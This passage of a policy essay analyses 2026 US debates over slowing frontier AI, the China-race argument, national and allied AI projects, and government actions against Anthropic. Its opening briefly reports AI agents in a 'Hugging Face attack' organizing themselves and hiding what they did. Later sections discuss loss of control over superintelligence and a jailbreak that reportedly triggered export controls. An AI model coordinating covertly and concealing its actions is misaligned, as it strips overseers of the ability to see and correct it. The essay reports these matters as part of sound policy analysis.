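The simplest explanation for the executives' change of position is that they were frightened. In the Hugging Face attack, agents had organized themselves and hidden what they did. In early September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's alignment science lead echoed the warning. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that these events, and evidence of people trying to use AI for bioweapons, turned an abstract worry into a public one.

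The companies also had something to lose. AI stocks fell after the executives spoke, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had made the same comparison in July.

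Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came when Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that an industry can police itself. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf answers that supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went public on November 19, in what the Associated Press described as the largest initial public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

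The share sale is good evidence that Anthropic still had commercial aims despite its fears, but it doesn't show that the call for pacing was meant to protect the company's position. By Karpf's account, OpenAI and Google were behind Anthropic, so they had no obvious reason to help keep it ahead. Commercial motives explain the proposals about China better. Shultz argues that distillation is a business problem that Amodei presents as a national security threat. A crackdown on distillation would certainly help Anthropic against cheap Chinese competitors, whatever its other effects.

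Chinese commentators mostly thought the purpose of Amodei's slowdown plan was to preserve America's lead. China's commerce ministry took his essay as another sign that America wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to the Global Times, a state newspaper cited in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, one of the researchers the newspaper interviewed, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the gap. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

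They had read the essay correctly on this point, since Amodei said openly that he wanted to keep the lead and deny China chips. The ministry was wrong to treat the essay as American policy, because Trump had just rejected its main proposal and had been letting Nvidia sell China better chips. An earlier Anthropic proposal had made fewer demands specifically of China. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, it described a conditional pause that frontier laboratories in several countries would begin together, subject to verification. Under the September plan, democracies would coordinate first while tightening controls on China, which gives Chinese readers more reason to be suspicious.

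Some people who build Chinese models also distrusted Anthropic. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog that he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would develop the same models if he stopped. Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. In it, Liu says he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He was writing about companies and his own career more than about nations, but his reasoning resembles that of an American executive who will not slow down alone. A plan to widen Anthropic's lead would do little to reassure him.

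The three readings are compatible. Amodei can sincerely fear losing control of AI, want America to stay ahead, and run a company that would profit from weaker Chinese competition. His motives matter less than whether the plan would work. The plan depends partly on Chinese cooperation, and the chip controls that give America time to slow down also make that cooperation harder to get.

### The White House accord

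On September 29, about two weeks after Trump's remarks in Ireland, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the accord to machines far beyond human ability. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition.

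On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Amodei got something close to his first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already begun working with. His second step was meant to limit the pace of development, which the commitments with deadlines do not do. Auditors can examine a company without delaying its models, so Trump could accept them and still say he had not slowed America down. He had made a similar choice in June, when he signed a voluntary order on frontier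 models after cutting the review period.

The China-race argument may explain where Trump drew that line, but other explanations are at least as plausible. He disliked regulation anyway, and a voluntary accord did not require an act of Congress. The leading companies had already offered to admit outside evaluators, so he faced little resistance. Public alarm was growing five weeks before the midterm elections, which gave the White House a reason to be seen acting.

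### A limit on capability and a proposed ban

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for the limits that the White House had not granted. He suggested legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still used the China-race argument against a pause, repeating that stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many earlier users of that argument would have opposed the rules he suggested.

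On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2017, by contrast, Altman had sought public money to match a supposed Chinese AGI project.

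The proposal requires a way to measure models' ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results and can make them more capable without improving their predictions of text.

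A ceiling on capability is more vulnerable to the China-race argument than Amodei's rule is. His rule lets American companies speed up again before they have used up their lead, whereas a ceiling that binds only American companies makes them wait until their safeguards are ready, however long that takes, and a Chinese competitor that keeps working will eventually catch up. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, which suggests that they would accept that risk in an extreme case. The objection would be much weaker if Chinese companies joined the agreement, but each side would then have to verify the other's measurements.

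The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further than any of these proposals. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That is close to the speed limit Amodei wants, so a bill on this subject could attract support from a frontier developer.

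Reason's headline objection, that the bill would make existing AI a crime, has nothing to do with China. But the China-race argument is stronger against this bill than against the disclosure laws and voluntary reviews people had used it to oppose. The bill would stop American work on the most advanced systems without binding Chinese developers, and an indefinite stop would outlast any American lead. Trump's warnings to people who want to slow AI apply directly to the sponsors, as does Amodei's objection to a pause.

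Supporters of a ban can answer that there is no benefit in building superintelligence first if nobody can control it. Bauschard raises a version of this point against Amodei, asking why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national power. Bauschard thinks that Amodei treats AI as a danger to humanity in one part of the essay and as an obedient weapon in the part on China. This is somewhat unfair, because Amodei says in the part on China that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control. Bauschard's question is a better challenge to Trump and Bessent, who spoke of winning without saying how the winner would stay in control. Even so, an American ban would not by itself stop China from building an uncontrollable system. That would require a similar commitment from Beijing.

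### Whether companies can take the argument back

Trump's refusal shows that officials can now make the China-race argument without the companies' support. In May he used it to put off an order after David Sacks raised the industry's concerns. In September he used it against the leaders of several of the companies it was supposed to protect. If he had only been passing on the industry's wishes, he would probably have wavered when those leaders changed their minds.

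This is an imperfect test because the companies never fully dropped the argument. Altman and Musk left it out of their replies, but Zuckerberg had repeated it a month earlier, and Amodei endorsed its central fear while rejecting the usual conclusion. An official who wanted to dismiss the slowdown could quote Amodei on the danger of a Chinese lead and ignore his rule about how much of the American lead to give up.

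Officials have also decided for themselves which policies the race requires. They rejected a slowdown and kept chip controls out of the September talks with China, but the administration had allowed sales of better chips to Chinese customers over Amodei's objections. If companies controlled the argument, Amodei, its most prominent corporate advocate, would probably not have lost on both the slowdown and the chips. But Nvidia got the chip sales it wanted, so officials may have listened to a different company.

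Each developer can still slow its own work or let in evaluators without asking the president, but it cannot easily make its competitors slow down too. Amodei expects such coordination to need government support, so officials who believe in the race with China can block the part of his plan that matters most for the pace of development.

Another researcher quoted by the Global Times, Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security and the future of civilization, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Governments often regulate or own infrastructure of this kind, and some Americans were already calling for public ownership of AI. A company that has told officials for years that the nation's survival depends on its models will find it hard to argue against giving the nation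 a say in how the company is run.

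## Proposals for a single American project

People who want a national AI project usually fear, as opponents of regulation do, that China will build the most powerful AI first. They conclude that the state should do more, by funding, guarding or taking charge of frontier AI. Several call their proposal a "Manhattan Project", after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Yet most of the proposals would give existing companies money and protection and leave them in business.

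### Altman's warning about a Chinese project

Sam Altman used this reasoning early, warning of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking for public money for OpenAI. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarizes the *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, reports that Altman made the claim repeatedly from 2017 onward and that when intelligence officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

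The account relies on unnamed officials recalling old conversations. But Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and spoke with Altman several times, according to the podcast site Brapodd.

OpenAI was then a small nonprofit. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the government would have owned its results, or that competitors such as DeepMind would have had to stop. The supposed Chinese project was the reason for the payment, so the request became much less persuasive once officials looked for that project and found nothing.

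In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that Altman constantly compares himself to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. But that laboratory belonged to the government and Oppenheimer answered to an Army general, while Altman wanted public money for a laboratory of his own. OpenAI later raised billions privately, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

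### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One chapter, *The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, but he also recommends the project, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options.

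In the forecast, AI systems begin to automate software engineering and other office work. Then something frightens officials in Washington, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expects the Pentagon to deal with the AI companies roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without an outright government takeover. AI laboratories, cloud providers and the state would form a joint venture, and the laboratories would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks). They would continue as contractors but could no longer decide for themselves what to build.

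Aschenbrenner's project would use every chip it could find, and its leaders would enforce a nonproliferation regime abroad. A company outside the project would therefore have little opportunity to train a frontier model, though he never says that the law would forbid it. Once the danger had passed, companies inside and outside the project could develop civilian products, much as Boeing used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

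China appears in the essay as both a competitor and a thief, and the theft argument is the more distinctive. If the best American laboratory is *L* months ahead of what Chinese developers could build alone, and Chinese spies could copy its newest model *t* months after training, the real lead is the smaller of *L* and *t*. Faster research and chip controls can increase *L*, but if *t* is close to zero, they would add almost nothing to the real lead, and lighter regulation would not help either. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort without help from American intelligence agencies.

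That is a good reason for the government to help protect laboratories, but it could protect five of them without merging them. Aschenbrenner gives other reasons that better support a merger. One is that no chief executive should personally command a technology as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Another is that competing companies will rush through the most dangerous period, because a company that used part of the American lead to work on safety would fall behind the others unless they did the same. Both reasons would still apply if China had no AI industry.

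According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure were holding up by May 2026, but most of his political predictions were not. No laboratories had merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a project of this kind. Export controls had loosened. The forecast still has more than a year to run. It may also help bring about what it predicts, since officials who expect a race with China are more likely to start one.

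### The commission's recommendation

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 the commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional wrote that the proposal "caused every AI policy researcher's phone to light up simultaneously".

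The specific steps were more ordinary than the name. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, recommends that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund those contracts. It also recommends that Congress have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for scheduling industrial orders, so that suppliers would serve the project before other customers. The recommendation does not give the government ownership of any model or require companies without contracts to stop work.

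Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, confirmed this reading to Axios (2025). He said the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which did not address whether anyone could control it.

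The commission's own chapter only partly supports a race to AGI. In its key findings, the commission says that the United States leads the world in AI models and that China is pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced ones. The findings cover Chinese military uses of AI but mention no Chinese AGI program. Kuiken replied that America should always expect to be surprised by how far China has come, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to notice. This is a sensible reason to watch China closely but a weaker reason to spend heavily, because a lack of evidence could never count against it.

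The chapter also lists China's difficulties, including the "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system", and shortly afterward recommends that Washington direct a large program. The commissioners could answer that contracts with private companies avoid those inefficiencies, but their proposal would then depend on keeping those companies.

SCSP, the group Eric Schmidt founded, made a similar request that winter. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* called for the government to organize "moonshot" programs on the model of the Manhattan Project so that America would win the AGI competition with China. It referred to multiple programs and cost-effective moves, which suggests public support for many efforts more than a single organization.

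Congress has not created the program. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, devotes a chapter to what it calls "China’s Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission now wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open models in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. It also wants exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. These proposals would limit what China can sell and buy, but would not involve the state in building AGI.

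### *America's Superintelligence Project*

The most detailed plan was *America's Superintelligence Project*, which the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people for it, including special forces operators, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers, about how a national project could work and how it might fail.

Their main claim is that America has no lead to lose until it secures its laboratories. American intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can and do. The Chinese government could therefore learn of an advance at OpenAI before the American government did. Security professionals described to them a likely sequence in which a laboratory comes close to superintelligence, Chinese spies copy what they need, saboteurs then disable the laboratory's data centers, and a Chinese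 company finishes the work.

A former special forces operator who toured a data center estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. But the authors redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Their claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory also goes further than the public cases they cite, such as a Google engineer who stole trade secrets and hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees.

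Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy should supervise the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large construction programs. The frontier laboratories would run the research in a public-private partnership. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work from day to day.

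Cost is another reason to keep the companies involved. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. The proposal assumes that Congress is unlikely to pay that much, so private investors would continue to fund AI capabilities in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control, which investors neglect.

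The plan's footnotes, though, come closer to a consolidated project. The profit-sharing arrangement should concentrate investment "in a single project", and the partners might divide revenue according to each company's market value at the time of a merger. The paper concedes that this could let the largest laboratories capture their regulator. A company left outside could legally carry on but would struggle to raise money against a competitor with government protection and tax advantages.

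China shapes almost every part of the plan. Besides defending its own laboratories, America would "actively delay" Chinese progress through operations that the report mostly redacts. The project would therefore be part of a covert conflict from the start. Harris and Harris accept that this could cause escalation, but argue that a private company close to superintelligence would also provoke sabotage.

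They are less convincing about what China is doing. They say a trillion yuan of AI investment, announced days after OpenAI's Stargate project, could be viewed as the start of a nationally coordinated plan for superintelligence. They value the investment at $275 billion, twice the figure at market exchange rates, because money buys more in China. That adjustment makes sense for salaries and buildings but not for imported chips. More importantly, a country may invest in AI infrastructure for many reasons, and the United States was also investing in it at the time.

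The authors also worry about their own project. Success would leave a handful of people in control of an enormously powerful technology, and a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, an idea borrowed from the rules for launching nuclear weapons. They also want officials to be able to halt development after a security breach or signs that nobody could control the system. They even hope that better intelligence on China would give America the choice not to build superintelligence at all, which suggests that they don't put winning above everything else.

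### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration has compared a much less drastic program to the Manhattan Project. In early 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that America was at the start of a new Manhattan Project, according to Fortune (2025). On November 24, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

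The mission is meant to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the atomic bomb program, is to link its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and to let AI agents help plan and run experiments. The order does not direct anyone to build AGI.

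The government owns the laboratories and the platform, and companies supply chips, cloud services and models. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies remain free to build and sell their own frontier models.

The order says that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" but does not name China. As with Google's submission on the AI Action Plan, readers in Washington could be expected to infer that the rival was China.

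### Money for the companies

| Proposal | Who would own or run the work | Companies outside it | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's reported pitch, 2017 | OpenAI, with public money | Could continue | A supposed Chinese AGI project to match |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast, 2024 | A joint venture of companies and the state, under government direction | Little room at first; civilian products later | Race and theft |
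| The commission's recommendation, 2024 | Companies, under government contracts | Could continue, with lower priority for supplies | Race to be first |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Laboratories, under Energy Department supervision | Legal, but short of investment | Theft, sabotage and race |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | The Energy Department owns the platform; companies own their models | Continue as before | Implied, but not named |

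Three of the five proposals involve paying or working with companies while leaving the market as it is. The other two, by Aschenbrenner and by Harris and Harris, would reduce the number of independent developers but still keep the existing companies as contractors or partners. None of the five explicitly calls for exclusivity.

The companies have the researchers, the chips and most of the money, so anyone who wants quick results needs their cooperation. They also have good reason to welcome proposals of this kind. A firm can consistently cite China both to resist a testing rule and to accept a government contract, as OpenAI's 2025 submission showed. It would find it much harder to accept a proposal that gave the contract to a competitor or let the government veto its products.

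### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government twice tried to control the actions of Anthropic, an American frontier developer, without creating a single project or buying shares in the company. Both attempts came close to soft nationalization.

The first began with a contract in July 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million for AI services. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

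In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to provide its models to the military on his terms. If it refused, he could designate it a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. He also threatened to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Dario Amodei pointed out in his refusal that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential.

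Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Brapodd notes that Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position days earlier.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. By then Hegseth had cost Anthropic government business, but he had neither made it drop its two restrictions nor used the Defense Production Act.

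China was a secondary theme. Emil Michael, Hegseth's deputy for technology, told CBS News that the military had to be ready for what China was doing. Amodei also invoked authoritarian rivals, saying that Anthropic had given up revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither remark bears much on the central disagreement over whether a company may set conditions on the military's use of its product, since someone who fears China could take either side.

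### The order on foreign nationals

The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed in June were more effective. They took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market as the debate over the postponed executive order was ending. The department's order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after Anthropic launched the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't orders Anthropic to disable its newest AI models worldwide*.

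The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it require a particular company to get a license for particular exports without issuing a new general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it could provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The restriction applied inside the United States because export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

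Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied with a rule about foreigners.

The immediate reason seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Defense One (2026) cites a report that the department acted after another company claimed to have found one. Anthropic said there had been a "misunderstanding". It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The company had an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because researchers regularly find jailbreaks in new models.

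Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Export controls had traditionally covered the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had extended them to the use of a model. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer but no copy of the model. Anthropic complied first and negotiated afterward. By the end of June, Mayer Brown reports, the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners. The restriction on the product line had ended by November, when Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 described that model as generally available.

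It is unclear whether the department cited China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not disclose the order, which Anthropic said was based on "national security authorities". The order did not single out China, since it treated a hospital in Britain the same as a laboratory in Beijing. It also conflicted with the version of the China-race argument in which winning means that the world runs on American technology, because cutting off every foreign customer at once helps Chinese competitors.

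The Pentagon had relied on its power as a customer, so Anthropic could refuse and lose the sales. When the Commerce Department used its power to forbid, Anthropic had to obey within hours. The government therefore does not need a national project, or even a good argument about China, to stop a frontier developer from selling its best product. Making a company build what officials want is harder, and the natural tools would be contracts or the Defense Production Act.

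### Public ownership for other reasons

Some people, including the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman and the security expert Bruce Schneier, want public control of AI for reasons other than beating China.

In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, Schneier argues that people will come to treat AI assistants as friends, although they are services run by companies whose interests may differ from their users'. He wants governments to regulate those companies and support public AI models, which universities, nonprofits or the government itself could build. Public models would be politically accountable in a way that companies' models are not.

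Schneier's proposal is nationalization only in a loose sense, because he would have public models compete with corporate ones. His argument does not depend on China developing AI. A public model could meet his goal of giving people a trustworthy alternative even if it trailed the frontier by a year, whereas Aschenbrenner's project would fail by its own standard if it trailed China by a month.

The two kinds of public control could conflict. A project built to beat China would keep its methods secret, vet its staff and serve the military first, while Schneier wants models that the public can inspect and influence. People who support a national project in the hope of more democratic AI might get an institution less open than the companies it absorbed.

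### The case against a Manhattan Project

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, accepts that America is competing with China in AI and wants the government to do less. He credits the light regulation of the 1990s with producing America's dominant internet companies. In 2024 he proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation, an idea House Republicans took up the following year. By his reasoning, a national project would give up America's advantage over a state-directed competitor. Officials would have to choose which companies and methods to back, and a newcomer with a better idea might be excluded.

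Some evidence for this view comes from supporters of a project. The commission listed state direction among China's weaknesses, and the specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted did not trust the government to run research. But the AI industry is less open to newcomers than the internet was in the 1990s, because training a model costs billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner expected only two or three leading developers to remain in any case. Theft is also a problem for Thierer's argument, because rivals may steal what a fast and inventive company with poor security develops.

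Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear nonproliferation, criticizes describing AI in nuclear terms. The Manhattan Project is a poor model for an AI project in several respects, beginning with ownership. The commission asked for contracts with industry but not for public ownership. Kuiken told Axios that the bomb program consisted of such contracts, and in a sense he was right, since the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. But the government owned the plant and everything it produced, and for years after the war it kept reactors and nuclear fuel out of private hands.

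The Army also had no bomb industry to absorb in 1942. Frontier developers have investors, customers and products that hundreds of millions of people use, so merging them would disrupt much more than a research program. Physicists could settle whether the bomb worked with a single test, but people still disagree about what would count as AGI, which makes it hard to say when a project had finished or who had won. Harris and Harris acknowledge another difference, that a nuclear weapon's power lies mostly in destruction, while whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to reshape the world directly.

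An American superintelligence project would be nearly impossible to keep secret, unlike the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves hid from most of Congress and even from the vice president. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the electricity use of a superintelligence cluster would give it away, so China would know about the project from the start and could respond.

In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, concluded in a paper quoted by Fortune that a push for a superweapon "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". Schmidt's own organization had recommended Manhattan-style programs a few months earlier. The three expected a state that feared permanent defeat to sabotage its rival's project before it could succeed. Harris and Harris, who consulted Hendrycks, think such sabotage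 is just as likely if private companies do the work. That may be true once a company is visibly close to superintelligence. Before then, China can more easily tolerate a commercial product than a government program whose declared purpose is a lasting advantage over China.

The history of the bomb also warns that a project can outlast the threat that justified it. Scientists urged President Roosevelt to act because they feared that Germany would build an atomic weapon first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German program was still at an early stage. The Americans continued their project and used the bomb against Japan the next summer.

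## Proposals for a project shared among allies

British and Canadian scientists helped build the bomb in the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, and Britain had to develop its own weapon. Allies who joined an American AI project could reasonably fear the same treatment. The leading AI companies have asked for a looser arrangement in which friendly governments coordinate their trade rules and buy American AI while the companies keep developing it.

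Describing China's competitor as a group of democracies gives people outside the United States a reason to accept the argument. A Dutch or Japanese official has little stake in American market share but may well want democracies to have the strongest AI. Including allies also makes it more plausible that export controls can hold China back, because ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips.

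Cooperation among allies only partly answers the case against limits on developers. If every democracy adopted the same testing rule, American companies could no longer complain that it made them lose ground to French or British ones, but the rule still wouldn't apply to Chinese developers.

### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed what he and analysts at RAND call an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and deny adversaries the hardware to keep up. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei expected that rivals such as China, excluded at first, would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing with a stronger opponent.

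In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. A coalition, like a single country, could win the race and still lose control of what it built. This objection is strong against a coalition that uses its whole lead to go faster, but weaker against Amodei's position in September 2026, which was to use the lead for safety.

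A critic in the magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and objects to giving powerful AI to the American military. Amodei has conceded part of this. According to The Decoder, the central demand of his January 2026 essay was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The next month the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over contract terms that barred uses including mass surveillance of Americans. A coalition would need a way to hold its strongest member to Amodei's condition, and he has not proposed one.

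### OpenAI's Compact for AI

The Compact for AI that OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025 is much narrower. Members would ease the flow of money and supplies to AI infrastructure and agree on common standards for protecting data centers. OpenAI hoped the compact would grow into a global network that could compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

To gain market share, OpenAI told officials to treat the world outside China and its few allies as the total market, and to win over as many as possible of the countries that would prefer to "build AI on democratic rails". Under its proposal, the US government would coordinate bans on Huawei chips among its partners, which would get easier access to American technology. OpenAI did not suggest giving partner governments any say over what its models could do or when it released them.

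### Anthropic's plan for a two-year lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 14, 2026, makes the boldest claim about what allied governments could achieve without a joint project. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wrote that with quick action "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

The paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the economy and the military balance. In one, the lead over China is 12 to 24 months and growing. An American company releases a far better model, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese systems running on older chips are spreading quickly through poorer countries.

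To reach the better outcome, Anthropic calls for closing the gaps in the chip controls and acting against distillation, which it says Chinese companies carry out through thousands of fake accounts. Amodei repeated these requests in September. Anthropic also supports the Trump administration's program to export American AI.

The claim about the lead depends on computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and discover fewer ways to improve their models. The disadvantage grows once models help design their successors. On this account, Chinese companies have stayed close partly because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train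 their best models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import.

Anthropic does not show how its measures would add up to a 12-month lead, let alone a 24-month one. If the lead were six months now, the measures would have to at least double it. The company also credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy. The more of their progress comes from those strengths, the less America would gain by closing the gaps.

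In its paper, Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It therefore treats the China-race argument as one of the dangers of a narrow lead, which a longer lead would reduce. But Anthropic does not say how long a lead would be enough, and an opponent of regulation could always ask for a few more months. Amodei's September rule, that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead, partly answers this question. A lead of 12 to 24 months would just cover the "extra year or two" of safety research he wanted.

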